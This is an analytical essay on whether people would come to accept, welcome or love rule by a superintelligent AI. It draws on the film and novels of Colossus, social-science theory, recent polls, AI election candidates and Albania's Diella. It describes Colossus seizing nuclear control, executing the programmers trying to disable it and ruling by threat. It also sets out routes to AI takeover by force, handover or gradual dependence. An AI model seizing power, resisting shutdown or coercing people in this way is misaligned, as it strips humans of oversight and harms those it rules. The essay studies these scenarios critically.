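# Would people come to accept or welcome rule by a superintelligent AI? Self-interest, fear, awe and attachment

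## The prediction and the terms it uses

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. Much of the writing about such systems is about whether one could take control of a society and how people might prevent it. A separate question is how people would behave and feel afterwards. They might obey only because they had to, or they might come to accept the AI's rule, prefer it to human government, or even love the AI. The answer depends more on psychology and politics than on computer science. No AI rules a society today, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from opinion surveys, experiments in which AI systems make decisions about people, research on emotion and persuasion, and the history of dictatorships and foreign occupations.

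The clearest statement of the prediction that people would come to accept or welcome rule by a superintelligent AI is the closing speech of *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a 1970 American film that Joseph Sargent directed from a 1966 novel by the British writer D. F. Jones. The short speech makes several forecasts, and a listener can believe some of them without believing the rest.

### The Colossus speech

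In the film, Charles Forbin designs Colossus, a computer that controls America's nuclear missiles. He seals it inside a mountain so that no enemy can disable it, which means its makers cannot either. Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and the two machines link up. When the two governments cut the link, the computers launch missiles, and one destroys a Soviet town. Forbin's colleagues try to overload Colossus while both governments secretly disarm its warheads. Colossus has the programmers behind the overload executed, blows up a missile site in each country, and addresses the world.

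*Overview — Colossus* (2019), an article on a website about interfaces in science fiction films, has a long transcript of the address. TCM's film database entry, *The Forbin Project*, has most of the same text. The steps of the argument follow, each with the kind of claim in parentheses.

1. People must obey or die, and obedience will bring "the peace of plenty and content". (A threat, which implies a forecast about behavior: people will obey.)
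2. Colossus will prevent war by restraining human beings, who are their own worst enemy. (A promise about the ruler's conduct.)
3. Colossus has killed thousands in order to establish control and save millions later. (A justification.)
4. As time passes, believing in Colossus and understanding its value will come to seem natural. (Feeling, or at least belief.)
5. People will defend Colossus with a fervor that rests on "the most enduring trait in man: self-interest". (Behavior, with a feeling attached.)
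6. Famine, overpopulation and disease will end, and new machines will extend human knowledge. (A promise, which supplies the self-interest.)
7. People will complain of losing their freedom, but freedom is an illusion. They will lose only their pride, and pride suffers less under a machine than under other humans. (Feeling.)
8. In time, people will regard Colossus "not only with respect and awe, but with love". (Feeling.)

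Forbin answers the last of these with "Never!" Accounts differ on whom Colossus means. *Evil AI @ The Movies* (Pynadath, 2007) presents the prediction as a message to the whole world, while other plot summaries have Colossus speaking to Forbin alone. In the novel, according to *The Colossus Trilogy* (Dellinger, 2019), Colossus expects both Forbin and other humans to respect and love it.

The forecasts about behavior are modest. Most people obey when the alternative is death, and at least some would probably defend a ruler that had ended famine. An observer could check both forecasts by watching what people do. The forecasts about feeling need other evidence, and Colossus offers hardly any argument for them. Self-interest gives people a reason to defend their source of food and medicine while the supply lasts, but no reason to love it. Colossus relies on the passage of time to turn self-interest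 into love.

Pynadath, who was writing a humorous series on evil computers in films, makes the same distinction. He finds respect and awe believable but thinks Colossus is optimistic to expect love from a population it has enslaved. He expects Forbin's refusal to be the more common response, though he grants that the appeal to self-interest has some logic. A University of Southern California web essay on the film, *Colossus*, attributes the public's compliance to nuclear threats and finds a "weary defeatism" in the ending. That suggests a reaction missing from the speech, which is that people might stop resisting because they have given up, without feeling gratitude or awe.

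A human dictator could make most of the eight claims, but the one about pride depends on the ruler being a machine. Colossus claims that people mind domination less when the ruler is not a rival of their own kind. That may be false, but it is a specific claim about human psychology, and researchers can look for evidence on it before such a machine exists.

### How Jones's sequels imagine the outcome

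Jones's first novel leaves the question more open than the film does. Forbin vows "Never!", but the book ends with an ambiguous "Never?" Jones returned to the question in *The Fall of Colossus* (1974) and *Colossus and the Crab* (1977).

The second novel opens five years later. Colossus has abolished war and poverty, and in Dellinger's reading, its predictions about human reactions seem to have come true. One movement, the Sect, worships the machine as a god and treats "Father Forbin" as its apostle. Another, the Fellowship, works in secret to destroy it, and Forbin's wife, Cleo, is among its leaders. The first edition's dust jacket, reproduced on the Goodreads page for *The Fall of Colossus*, describes a world where people have nothing left to do except obey.

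Even within the story, it is hard to tell whether the worship is sincere. According to Hachette's description of *The Fall of Colossus*, the Sect enforces the machine's word and hunts for traitors under constant surveillance, and the penalty for anti-machine activity is beheading. Citizens therefore have good reason to pray loudly whatever they feel. Jones also leaves Forbin's feelings ambiguous. Forbin despises the cult but has reconciled himself to the machine's rule. Two Goodreads reviewers go further. One writes that Forbin now loves Colossus, and the other that the old prophecy about him proved correct. Yet Forbin helps to destroy Colossus after it imprisons Cleo.

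Colossus does not understand love, so it runs experiments to learn about it. In one, it tests whether an artist will die to save the *Mona Lisa*, and he does. In another, it re-enacts the Roman legend of the Sabine women to learn whether women come to love the men who abduct them. Jones has Cleo, one of the subjects, grow attached to a man who repeatedly rapes her. A Goodreads reviewer objects strongly that Jones presents this as a woman's true fulfilment. The episode is evidence only of what one novelist in the 1970s assumed about captives.

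In the last volume, the victory over Colossus proves disastrous. The rebels had help from Martians, who now want half of Earth's oxygen, and the former head of the Fellowship works with Forbin to switch the original Colossus back on. It remains humanity's guardian until people learn enough to guard themselves. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Jones, D F* entry, the sequels dilute the first book's warning, and they do make the picture less clear. Worshippers, conspirators and people who have accepted the machine all live under it at once, and a leading conspirator ends up needing it. Fiction cannot show how common each reaction would be, but a forecast that "people" will love their ruler leaves out how many people and which ones.

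### What counts as AI rule

AI rule means an arrangement in which an AI makes a society's binding decisions and people cannot readily overrule it. A government that asks an AI for advice and regularly rejects it is not under AI rule. Neither is a court that lets software set bail, provided that a judge can quickly reverse the result. A harder case is a parliament that keeps a formal veto but no longer uses it, because no member can follow the AI's reasoning and the last veto caused a week of blackouts. That parliament has probably lost control, even though it can still legally overrule the AI.

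An AI could reach this position by force, as Colossus does in the film. People there first experience its rule as a defeat that has just killed some of them, and they are under threat if they later say anything in its favor.

Humans could also put an AI in charge through a handover, a deliberate decision to give it control over humanity's collective future. Advocates of a handover usually argue that the AI would govern better than people do. The American president in the film makes a smaller version of this argument. *Overview — Colossus* includes his announcement that he has entrusted the nation's defense to the computer because its decisions are superior to any human's and it feels no fear, hate or envy. He means to delegate one task, but the computer becomes a ruler because the delegation is irrevocable and the task is controlling nuclear weapons. Even a true handover would bind people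 who voted against it and children born later, so the initial approval would be weak evidence of how everyone else would feel.

The remaining route is gradual dependence, in which nobody decides that an AI should rule. Ministries, firms and armies each let it settle a few more questions because it settles them well, the people who used to do the work retire, and eventually overruling the AI would cause more disruption than anyone will accept. There is no particular day on which people could have refused. *Colossus and the Crab* briefly shows such dependence when even the Martians, having disabled Colossus, must restart the parts of it that keep human society running.

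The routes can also follow one another, as they do in Jones's story, where a limited delegation leads to a seizure of power and then to dependence. His computer, Colossus, is an imperfect model of a superintelligence because affection baffles it, even though it masters mathematics that no human can follow. A superintelligence in the full sense would also far exceed the best human psychologists and persuaders. It could forecast people's feelings better than Colossus does and would be much better at changing them.

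### Four responses and a test for each

"Accepting" AI rule can mean anything from quiet compliance to devotion. Four terms distinguish these degrees of acceptance, each with a test that would, in principle, show whether a person had reached it.

| Response | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Doing what the ruler demands, for whatever reason | While threats and rewards are in force, does the person carry out orders? |
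| Acceptance | Not wanting to resist the arrangement, even when resisting would be safe | Once the threats stop, does the person still leave the arrangement alone? |
| Welcome | Preferring AI rule to the available alternatives | In a free and secret choice between AI rule and a specific alternative, does the person pick the AI? |
| Attachment | Caring about the ruler for its own sake, so that loyalty outlasts both its threats and its benefits | Once the benefits stop as well, does the person stay loyal? |

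Suppose Gwen Tully, a hospital pharmacist, has lived for eleven years under an AI that seized power and still executes saboteurs. It sets her hours and decides which drugs her hospital receives. One of those drugs, which the AI invented, keeps her father alive. Gwen follows every instruction, and she speaks warmly of the AI at staff meetings. An observer knows only that she complies, because her warm words could come from fear that her colleagues might report her.

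Now the AI announces that it will no longer punish opposition, and it keeps its word for years. A group in Gwen's town starts organizing to restore elected government and has a fair chance of succeeding. If Gwen joins, her obedience was only compliance. If she stays home because she doesn't want the AI to go, she accepts its rule. Her choice distinguishes compliance from acceptance only if she believes the promise and the group could win. Otherwise she may stay home because she suspects a trap or thinks the effort is hopeless.

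Gwen then votes in a secret ballot between the AI and a restored parliament. If she votes for parliament but feels she could live with either result, she accepts AI rule without welcoming it. If she votes for the AI because she doubts that a parliament could keep her father's drug in production, she welcomes AI rule out of self-interest, the reason Colossus gave.

Then the AI stops supplying the drug because it has found a better use for the ingredients, and a rival AI offers to take over the government and resume supplies. If Gwen changes sides, she supported the old AI for the benefits. If she campaigns for the old AI at her own expense, and would grieve if it were shut down even though its replacement is just as competent, she is attached to it. Gwen only has to vote for the AI to fit Colossus's forecast that people will defend it out of self-interest, but she has to stay loyal after the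 drug is gone to fit the forecast of love.

The four responses do not form a strict scale, because someone can show a stronger one without fully showing the weaker ones. A man who cheats on every tax the AI sets may have no wish to overthrow it, so he accepts its rule without fully complying. Someone else might be devoted to the AI and still admit that a parliament would govern better, much as people stay loyal to a failing football club. The tests are also much harder to run than to describe. If a ruler never lifts its threats, nobody, including the ruler, can find out which of its subjects accept it.

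### Kelman and Etzioni

Social scientists drew similar distinctions decades ago about influence between people. The psychologist Herbert Kelman's *Compliance, Identification, and Internalization* (1958) separated three ways a person may come to agree with someone else. In compliance, the person goes along to gain a reward or avoid a punishment, and continues only while being watched. In identification, the person adopts a view as part of a satisfying relationship with someone who holds it, and keeps the view while that relationship is on their mind. In internalization, the person adopts a view because it fits values they already have, and no longer needs the source to maintain it.

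Kelman tested the scheme in 1954, shortly before the US Supreme Court ruled against school segregation. Students at a Black college heard a recorded interview whose speaker argued that some Black colleges should stay all-Black even if the court ended segregation, a view the students opposed. Kelman kept the message the same but varied the speaker. In one version, the speaker was the head of a foundation who would cut off money to colleges whose students disagreed with him. In others, the speaker was an admired student leader or an expert professor. The students then filled in questionnaires under three conditions: signed, for the speaker to see; anonymous, straight after the recording; and anonymous again, a week or more later in a different setting.

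Agreement with the foundation head was highest on the signed forms and fell as soon as the students could answer anonymously. Agreement with the student leader held when answers were anonymous but faded by the later session. Agreement with the professor held up throughout. The experiment tested only one message on one issue, over weeks, and losing a grant is a much milder threat than being shot. Still, it shows that the method behind Gwen's tests, removing one support at a time and seeing what remains, can work.

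Kelman's categories do not exactly match the four responses. His "compliance" is narrower than the table's, which covers obedience for any reason. Identification is the closest to attachment, since both depend on a bond with someone in particular. Internalization can even work against a ruler. A citizen who had come to believe in an AI's principle that nobody should go hungry might turn against the AI if it let people starve.

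Kelman looked at what happens inside the person being influenced. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, in *A Comparative Analysis of Complex Organizations* (1961), distinguished three kinds of power by the means available to those in charge, and argued that each tends to go with a particular attitude among the people subject to it. Coercive power works through force or the threat of it, as in prisons, where inmates are hostile. Remunerative power works through pay and goods, as in businesses, where workers calculate whether the job is worth it. Normative power works through esteem, symbols and moral appeals, as in churches, where members feel committed.

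Colossus uses all three at once. It threatens death, promises plenty, and appeals to peace and knowledge as ends that people should value. Etzioni thought that such mixtures usually weaken themselves, because force leaves people too hostile to respond to moral appeals. He allowed for exceptions such as combat units, which combine harsh discipline with strong commitment. His cases were organizations inside a larger society, whose members had some life outside them and could often leave, while a world ruler's subjects would have no life outside its rule and no way to leave. On Etzioni's account, Colossus should expect hostility as long as people obey it mainly out of fear. Its prediction that people will come to love it would be more likely to come true if it threatened them less and came to rely mainly on rewards and moral appeals.

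## What people say today about being ruled by AI

Nobody has lived under AI rule, so people who answer polls about it are guessing. Most poll questions measure whether people would welcome AI rule, because respondents compare an imagined AI government with the human one they know. Respondents today can also answer without fear, which the subjects of a ruler like Colossus could not do. Two American polls, taken about a year apart, seem at first to contradict each other about how many people would choose AI rule.

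### The Blue Rose and Heartland polls

Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works mainly for Democrats, asked slightly more than 2,000 people, chosen to represent all American adults, about the futures that AI companies describe as success. It left out disasters such as human extinction. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reported the results in late November. Of the respondents, 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, 67% took a negative view of a future run by AI, and 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions. Similarly, 65% rejected a world without work, while 20% welcomed it and 15% were unsure. Fifty-eight percent said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing, and 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist.

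Teslo concludes that Americans reject even a future in which AI goes right. That is a fair reading of the majority, though the answers differ in degree. Since 59% rejected rule by a superintelligence and only 45% wanted no such agents to exist, at least 14% would put up with a superintelligence as long as it did not run the world. At least 8% disliked the idea of an AI-run future but did not reject living in a world run by superintelligence. Some of them may be close to accepting AI rule without welcoming it, and others may simply have reacted to the different wording. The 41% who did not reject rule by a superintelligence include people who were unsure, so not all of them wanted it. If they divided as people did on the question about work, about 23% of Americans would welcome a superintelligent ruler.

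Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) presented AI as a new threat in an economy that voters already consider rigged, and reported that 79% worried that the government had no plan for the displacement of whole industries. In March, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, had accused the firm of slanting an earlier AI survey. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) objected that Blue Rose led with the 69% who thought a superintelligent AI would be "mostly harmful" and buried a nearly even split on AI's future, with 44% optimistic and 41% pessimistic. It also complained that Blue Rose had shown respondents a political ad with a baseless claim about job losses.

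The complaint about the ad is serious, but it concerns a different survey from the November one. ITIF also dismisses the superintelligence question as science fiction, but that question is more useful than one about AI in general for a forecast about rule by a superintelligence. The two answers are compatible, since a person can hope for better medicine from AI and still expect a superintelligence to do harm.

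A poll from a year earlier seems to contradict Blue Rose's. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) describes a telephone and online survey of 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39, conducted from October 31 to November 2, 2025. The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, sponsored the survey. It found that 41% would support giving an advanced AI system control of most policy decisions, 49% would oppose it, and 10% were not sure. The margin of error was three percentage points.

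Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) lists the full questions. Respondents first rated Donald Trump's performance as president and said how they had voted in 2024. They then heard that advances in AI had led some people to suggest a more influential role for it, and that "Many Americans are unhappy with the effectiveness of federal and state government officials". Rasmussen then asked whether, if AI continued to improve, they would support a proposal "to take power away from most human lawmakers" and give an AI "the authority to control the majority of public policy decisions".

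Two more questions had the same form. One began with dissatisfaction with the Constitution and the Supreme Court, and asked about letting an AI determine people's rights, including rights to speech, religious practice and property. The other began with the war in Ukraine and other conflicts, and asked about giving an AI control of the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths from war.

| Power the AI would have | Strongly support | Somewhat support | Somewhat oppose | Strongly oppose | Not sure |
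|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most public policy decisions | 20% | 21% | 15% | 34% | 10% |
| The rights of individuals and families | 15% | 21% | 18% | 38% | 9% |
| The world's largest militaries | 15% | 20% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Opponents felt more strongly than supporters on all three questions. Still, 35% of these young voters would give an AI the kind of power that Colossus seizes in the film, for the purpose that Colossus claims. Donald Kendal, who directs the Heartland center behind the poll, sees "an AI strong man mentality" in the results. He thinks many young people consider their institutions so broken and corrupt that an AI could hardly do worse. He may be right, but respondents had encountered much the same idea in the questions just before they answered.

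### Why the results differ

Blue Rose found that 59% of adults rejected a world run by superintelligence, and Heartland found that 49% of young voters opposed giving an AI most policy decisions. This ten-point gap is smaller than the one between the headline figures, which are Blue Rose's 59% opposed and Heartland's 41% in favor. With random samples of these sizes, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than three or four points.

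Age could account for the whole gap between 49% and 59% opposition. People under 40 make up a little under two-fifths of American adults. If 49% of them oppose AI rule, opposition among older adults would have to be about 65% to bring the national figure to 59%. The Heartland poll is consistent with this, since 40% of voters aged 18 to 24 would let an AI control the largest militaries, compared with 30% of those aged 35 to 39.

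However, a poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), found more concern about AI among people under 30 than among those 60 or older. Young voters may be more likely than older ones to worry about AI and still prefer it to the politicians on offer.

Another difference between the samples is that Heartland's covers likely voters. It therefore leaves out young people who have given up on politics, and it is hard to guess whether they would be keener on an AI government or just indifferent to it. Support also varied by sex and race. On policy decisions, 46% of the young men and 37% of the young women supported the AI. On rights, support was 29% among white voters, 46% among Black voters and 50% among Hispanic voters. Young Americans are more racially diverse than older ones, so some of the apparent effect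 of age may reflect race, or racial groups' different experiences with government.

The wording of a question can also make a large difference to the answers. *Experiments in Wording Questions* (1941), by the American pollster Donald Rugg, is the classic demonstration. Rugg asked one group of Americans whether their country should allow public speeches against democracy, and 62% said no. He asked a similar group whether it should forbid such speeches, and only 46% said yes. Not allowing a speech is in practice the same as forbidding it, but the change of verb moved the result by 16 points.

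Heartland's wording gives much stronger cues than a single verb does. It reminds people of a grievance and asks them to assume that AI keeps improving. The military question adds a humane purpose. None of the three mentions a drawback, or whether anyone could take the power back if the AI governed badly. Some supporters may therefore have been picturing a trial period, but under the definition used here, an AI that a later Congress could readily dismiss would not be a ruler. The phrase "a world run by superintelligent AI" sounds total and permanent, and probably lowers support.

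Other sponsors also choose the conditions in their questions. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, asked about advanced AI that companies develop without proper safeguards. Its *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* found that two-thirds of adults thought such AI was likely to cause significant harm to humanity. Polls can differ even on the basic question of whether to stop AI development. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow it but not stop it. Two months later, 58% of people in Blue Rose's poll said they would push a button to stop it.

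Either age or wording alone could explain a ten-point gap, so nobody can say how much each contributed. A pollster could find out by giving each wording to a random half of one sample that included all ages. Until then, the safest conclusion is that roughly half to two-thirds of Americans oppose AI rule, and that a sizable minority would at least consider it.

### Using AI and letting it decide

Support for AI is much lower in questions about particular decisions than in Heartland's questions about running a country. In July 2026 a team led by Rutgers University researchers surveyed 5,154 American adults online. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in late 2024, and that 27% used AI every day. Yet fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI have the final say on hiring, lending,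 college admissions, parole or who gets a medical procedure first. Between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, wanted no AI involved at all. More people would accept an AI that only assists, with 34% allowing it in hiring and 26% in parole.

The team recruited people from online panels to fill quotas instead of sampling at random, and weighted the answers to match the population. This method can miss people who avoid technology, so the survey may well overstate how comfortable Americans are with AI.

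These answers are hard to reconcile with Heartland's. Even if everyone who would let an AI decide alone on loans were under 40, they would make up only about a quarter of that age group, far fewer than the 41% of young voters who would give an AI most policy decisions. Even allowing for the different samples, many young people must be willing to let an AI govern the country but not decide on a loan. One explanation is that people can easily imagine a machine turning them down for a loan with nobody there to hear their side, while "public policy" makes them think of politicians they already dislike. If so, support for AI rule would probably fall as people thought through the thousands of individual decisions it involves.

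Frequent use does not seem to remove people's worries either. About half of all respondents said they were worried about AI, and so did 48% of daily users. Katherine Ognyanova, a Rutgers professor who coauthored the report, says that using a tool is different from trusting it fully. The survey result counts against the idea that people will come to want an AI in charge just because they get used to it. It does not rule out AI rule through gradual dependence, which depends more on people using AI than on their wanting it in power. Nearly a third of employed respondents said their job already required them to use AI.

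Trust in AI's intentions depends heavily on the question. In the Rutgers survey, 46% expressed confidence in AI to act in the public interest. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), only 28.9% agreed that generative AI systems can operate in the public's best interest, and fewer than 30% thought such systems can make the right decisions without human supervision. More respondents to the Wisconsin survey called generative AI very or extremely risky for society (40.3%) than for their own lives (23%).

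In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed, according to Fortune. Respondents gave up nothing by saying so, and they might answer differently if human control meant slower cures or higher prices. But they did not endorse everything on the list as readily, and only about half gave the same importance to promoting technological innovation.

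Views on AI also follow party politics. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans in the Rutgers monitor had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, confidence had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans, while the national average hardly moved. A likely cause is that Republicans held the White House by then and President Trump was resisting efforts to slow AI down. Views on regulation were steadier, with 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans still wanting strict rules.

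Many people also fear what humans will do with AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from September, found that 73% of respondents were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, noted that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. This is weak support for Colossus's claim that people resent a machine's domination less than a human's, because the respondents were thinking about harm. A person can fear criminals with AI tools without being any happier to take orders from an AI.

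### Europe and China before ChatGPT

The best-known figures from outside the United States come from the *European Tech Insights* surveys by IE University in Madrid, which asked about AI in government before most people had talked to a capable chatbot. In 2019, one in four Europeans favored letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. Support was highest in the Netherlands, at 43%, and was 31% in Germany and Britain.

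Two years later the university surveyed 2,769 people in 11 countries about replacing some national parliamentarians with an AI that would have access to the respondents' data. This time 51% of Europeans were in favor. Support reached 66% in Spain, 59% in Italy and 56% in Estonia, while 69% of the British, 56% of the Dutch and 54% of Germans were against. In China 75% supported the idea, and in the United States 60% opposed it. As in the Heartland poll, younger people were more willing. More than 60% of Europeans aged 25 to 34 were in favor, while most people over 55 were not.

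The two surveys used different questions, so the apparent doubling of European support for AI rule may not be real. The 2021 question combined giving seats to an AI with cutting the number of politicians, which is popular without any AI. In a referendum in September 2020, about 70% of Italian voters chose to shrink their parliament by more than a third. That is more than the 59% in Italy who backed the cut with an AI attached, so the survey result is poor evidence of enthusiasm for AI rule. The Dutch result suggests that support had changed little, since 56% were against and at most 44% can have been in favor, about the same as in 2019.

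The Chinese figure is even harder to interpret. China's national legislature rarely opposes the Communist Party, so replacing its members might change little about who holds power. Respondents also may not have felt free to criticize a technology that the state promotes. The samples were small too, about 250 people per country. Still, the surveys show that the appeal of an AI legislator is not new or limited to the United States. Support for the idea differs more between countries than between the Blue Rose and Heartland results.

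### Votes for AI candidates

A secret ballot is a better test than a survey of whether people would welcome rule by AI, and a few people have tried to put an AI on the ballot. According to AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, the earliest attempt was probably in 2017, when a YouTuber named Evgeny Rodionov started a petition to enter Alisa, a Russian virtual assistant, in next year's presidential election. He apparently never filed the papers. In 2018 Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, in western Tokyo, promising to use AI to make policy. He came third with about 4,000 votes.

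In 2024, two candidates went further and asked voters to give a chatbot a role in government. Victor Miller, a library worker in Cheyenne, Wyoming, ran for mayor promising to let VIC, a chatbot he had built on ChatGPT, make the decisions while he acted as its human representative. He received 327 of roughly 11,000 votes, about 3%, in the August primary. In Britain, the businessman Steve Endacott stood for Parliament in Brighton Pavilion as the human behind "AI Steve". His chatbot would talk to constituents and draft policies from what they said, local people would vote on the policies, and Endacott would follow the result in Parliament. He finished last in the July general election with 179 votes, about 0.3%.

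Only Miller offered anything close to AI rule, and on a very small scale. The mayor of Cheyenne answers to state law and a city council, and voters can replace the mayor at the next election. Endacott's system would have bound an elected human to his constituents' wishes, which is nearly the opposite of an AI that people cannot overrule.

The low vote totals do not refute the polls. Independent and novelty candidates usually do badly, partly because voters don't want to waste a vote, and the chatbots of 2024 made frequent factual errors and were nothing like superintelligent. Still, 3% in Cheyenne is far below the 41% of young voters who liked the idea in the abstract. Many of that 41% are probably tired of politicians and would hesitate to vote for a specific AI on a real ballot.

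### Albania's AI minister

Albania has gone further than any other country in giving an AI a government title. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use online public services. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama made it a minister, shown on screen as a woman in traditional dress, and promised it would help rid public contracts of corruption. The idea that a machine should judge bids because human officials take bribes resembles the reasoning Kendal sees in young Americans.

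When Rama presented Diella to parliament, opposition lawmakers banged their desks and shouted over him, and the speaker ended the debate after 25 minutes. Gazment Bardhi, the parliamentary leader of the largest opposition party, called Diella a façade for government theft. AlgorithmWatch did not take Diella's title seriously either, noting that the decree only made Rama responsible for setting up and running a virtual ministry.

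By August 2026, prosecutors had charged the director and deputy director of the agency that built Diella, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). They accused senior officials at the agency of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. The contracts in question did not include the one for Diella, and the investigation was still open. The actor who is Diella's face and voice had also sued the government, alleging that it used them without her permission. The government denies this. Almost a year after appointing Diella, the government had not fully explained how the AI would oversee tenders.

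On October 8, Albania's Constitutional Court refused a request from thirty-nine opposition lawmakers to strike down the parts of two presidential decrees that dealt with Diella, the virtual minister. The court held that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, according to the announcement printed in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026). Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reported that the full ruling, issued on November 9, described Diella as an instrument for processing data in public procurement. The judges found that it is not a minister in the legal sense and has no legal capacity, so it does not have to meet the rules on who may hold office. Two dissenting judges would have annulled the provisions as unconstitutional.

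So the government won the case because Diella holds no power of its own. Rama now describes it in similar terms. On November 17 he announced that a second avatar, Gjon, would soon join Diella in handling procurement. According to Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni*, he said that losing bidders would be able to check the whole process by hand and that humans would still make the decisions. He hopes people will come to believe that the winners won fairly and the losers deserved to lose. That would be a kind of legitimacy, but for a procedure that people can inspect and correct.

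Albania is therefore not a case of AI rule, and the uproar is little evidence of how people would respond to it. The loudest critics were opposition politicians, who had reasons to attack anything Rama announced. Their main objection was that Diella distracted from corrupt humans, not that a machine had authority. People who want an AI in charge because humans are corrupt would still need humans to build, buy and maintain it, and in Albania prosecutors suspect the leaders of the agency that did so.

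### What hypothetical answers can predict

Surveys are most useful for predicting how people would vote on a handover to AI. On current figures, American voters would probably reject one, though the result might depend on whether they were thinking about corrupt politicians or about a machine refusing their loan. The surveys also suggest that an AI ruler would have supporters from the start. One in five young voters strongly supported letting an AI make most policy decisions. A minority of that size can have a lot of influence if it is organized and the ruler backs it, like the Sect in Jones's sequel.

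Polls are a much poorer guide to how people would react if an AI came to power in other ways. Heartland asked about a proposal that people could turn down, whereas Colossus kills thousands to establish control. Some of today's supporters would presumably turn against AI rule if it killed their neighbors. If people came to depend on AI gradually, the eight in ten Americans who want human control might never get a proposal to reject.

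The surveys are an even weaker guide to the views of people who have lived under an AI for years. Opinions often shift once a change takes effect, and the Rutgers monitor shows how quickly views of AI can move even without one. Respondents today are comparing an imaginary AI with a working human government. Thirty years into AI rule, many people would not have been born when these surveys were taken. They would know the AI from experience and have no memory of human government to compare it with. Surveys taken under the AI would have other problems, because respondents might be afraid to criticize it, and a superintelligence could be very good at persuading them.

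A more basic limit is that "Would you want this?" only measures whether people would welcome rule by AI. It doesn't measure whether they would resist an AI they had not wanted, or whether they might grow fond of it. Gwen Tully, the pharmacist whose father depends on a drug that the AI invented, could have honestly told Blue Rose in 2026 that she rejected a world run by superintelligent AI. Eleven years into the AI's rule, she might vote to keep it. Neither she nor the pollster could have known about the drug in 2026.

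## Self-interest as a reason to support AI rule

Colossus expects people to defend it out of self-interest. This prediction does not depend on its missiles, so an AI that never threatened anyone could win support in the same way. The argument has four steps.

1. The AI provides peace, health and wealth.
2. People value these things more than they value governing themselves.
3. People recognize that the AI is their source.
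4. Therefore people support its rule.

The benefits in step 1 are less secure than they look. According to Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, an optimistic essay on a science website, machines that run companies will have to please human customers to earn money for electricity, and those customers will get better goods and more leisure. The essay considers a superintelligent head of government much more dangerous, because governments write their own laws. People under an AI ruler cannot switch to a competitor, so the benefits last only as long as the AI chooses to provide them.

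Step 2 is doubtful for people who already live in democracies. *Estimating the Value of Democracy* (Adserà, Arenas and Boix, 2023) asked people in Brazil, France and the United States to choose between imaginary societies that differed in income, health care, elections and other features. Their choices implied that the average person would give up free elections only in exchange for several times their income. Few human governments could offer that much, but a superintelligence that took over most work might. It could also offer cures for cancer and dementia, and nobody has measured how people would weigh those against the vote.

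People can also fail to notice who is helping them, which would undermine step 3. The political scientist Suzanne Mettler reported in *Reconstituting the Submerged State* (2010) that 60% of American survey respondents who claimed the tax deduction for mortgage interest, and 44% of those who drew a Social Security pension, said they had never used a government social program. An AI that worked quietly through existing ministries might get as little credit. Colossus avoids this problem by announcing its achievements to the world, though listeners would have to trust that its claims were true.

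Even if steps 1 to 3 are true, step 4 does not follow, because people also have to believe they could not get the same benefits some other way.

### When support holds and when it collapses

A self-interested person compares life under the AI with the best alternative, and takes into account the cost of getting there and the chance of failing. Let V be the value to that person of life under the AI, and A the value of life under the best alternative. Let p be the chance that an attempt to bring about the alternative succeeds, F the value of life after a failed attempt, and C the cost of taking part. The person goes on supporting the AI as long as

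V > pA + (1 − p)F − C

Gwen Tully, whose father needs the AI's drug, might rate her life under the AI at 70 out of 100. A failed revolt would lower that to 40, and joining a revolt would take off 5 points for the time and worry involved. The table shows her in three situations, and the AI treats her exactly as before in all of them.

| Situation | A | p | Value of joining the revolt | Does she join? | Her vote in a free, secret ballot |
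|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A restored parliament could not make the drug | 60 | 0.5 | 45 | No | The AI |
| A foreign laboratory learns to make the drug | 90 | 0.5 | 60 | No | Parliament |
| The AI's human technicians side with the revolt | 90 | 0.8 | 75 | Yes | Parliament |

Gwen stops welcoming AI rule when the laboratory succeeds, because she would now vote for parliament. Her behavior does not change until the revolt has a good chance of winning, so an observer would see her support end suddenly, well after she had changed her mind. If other people reason as she does, each one who joins the revolt raises p for the rest, and a ruler could quickly lose a whole country.

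If the AI started executing failed rebels, F would drop from 40 to 0. In the last situation, joining would then be worth 67, and Gwen would stay home. The AI would have kept her obedience through fear, without making her life any better.

Attachment would keep Gwen loyal even after A exceeded V, but nothing in the condition produces it. Raising V makes it harder for an alternative to exceed it, but Gwen would still switch if one did.

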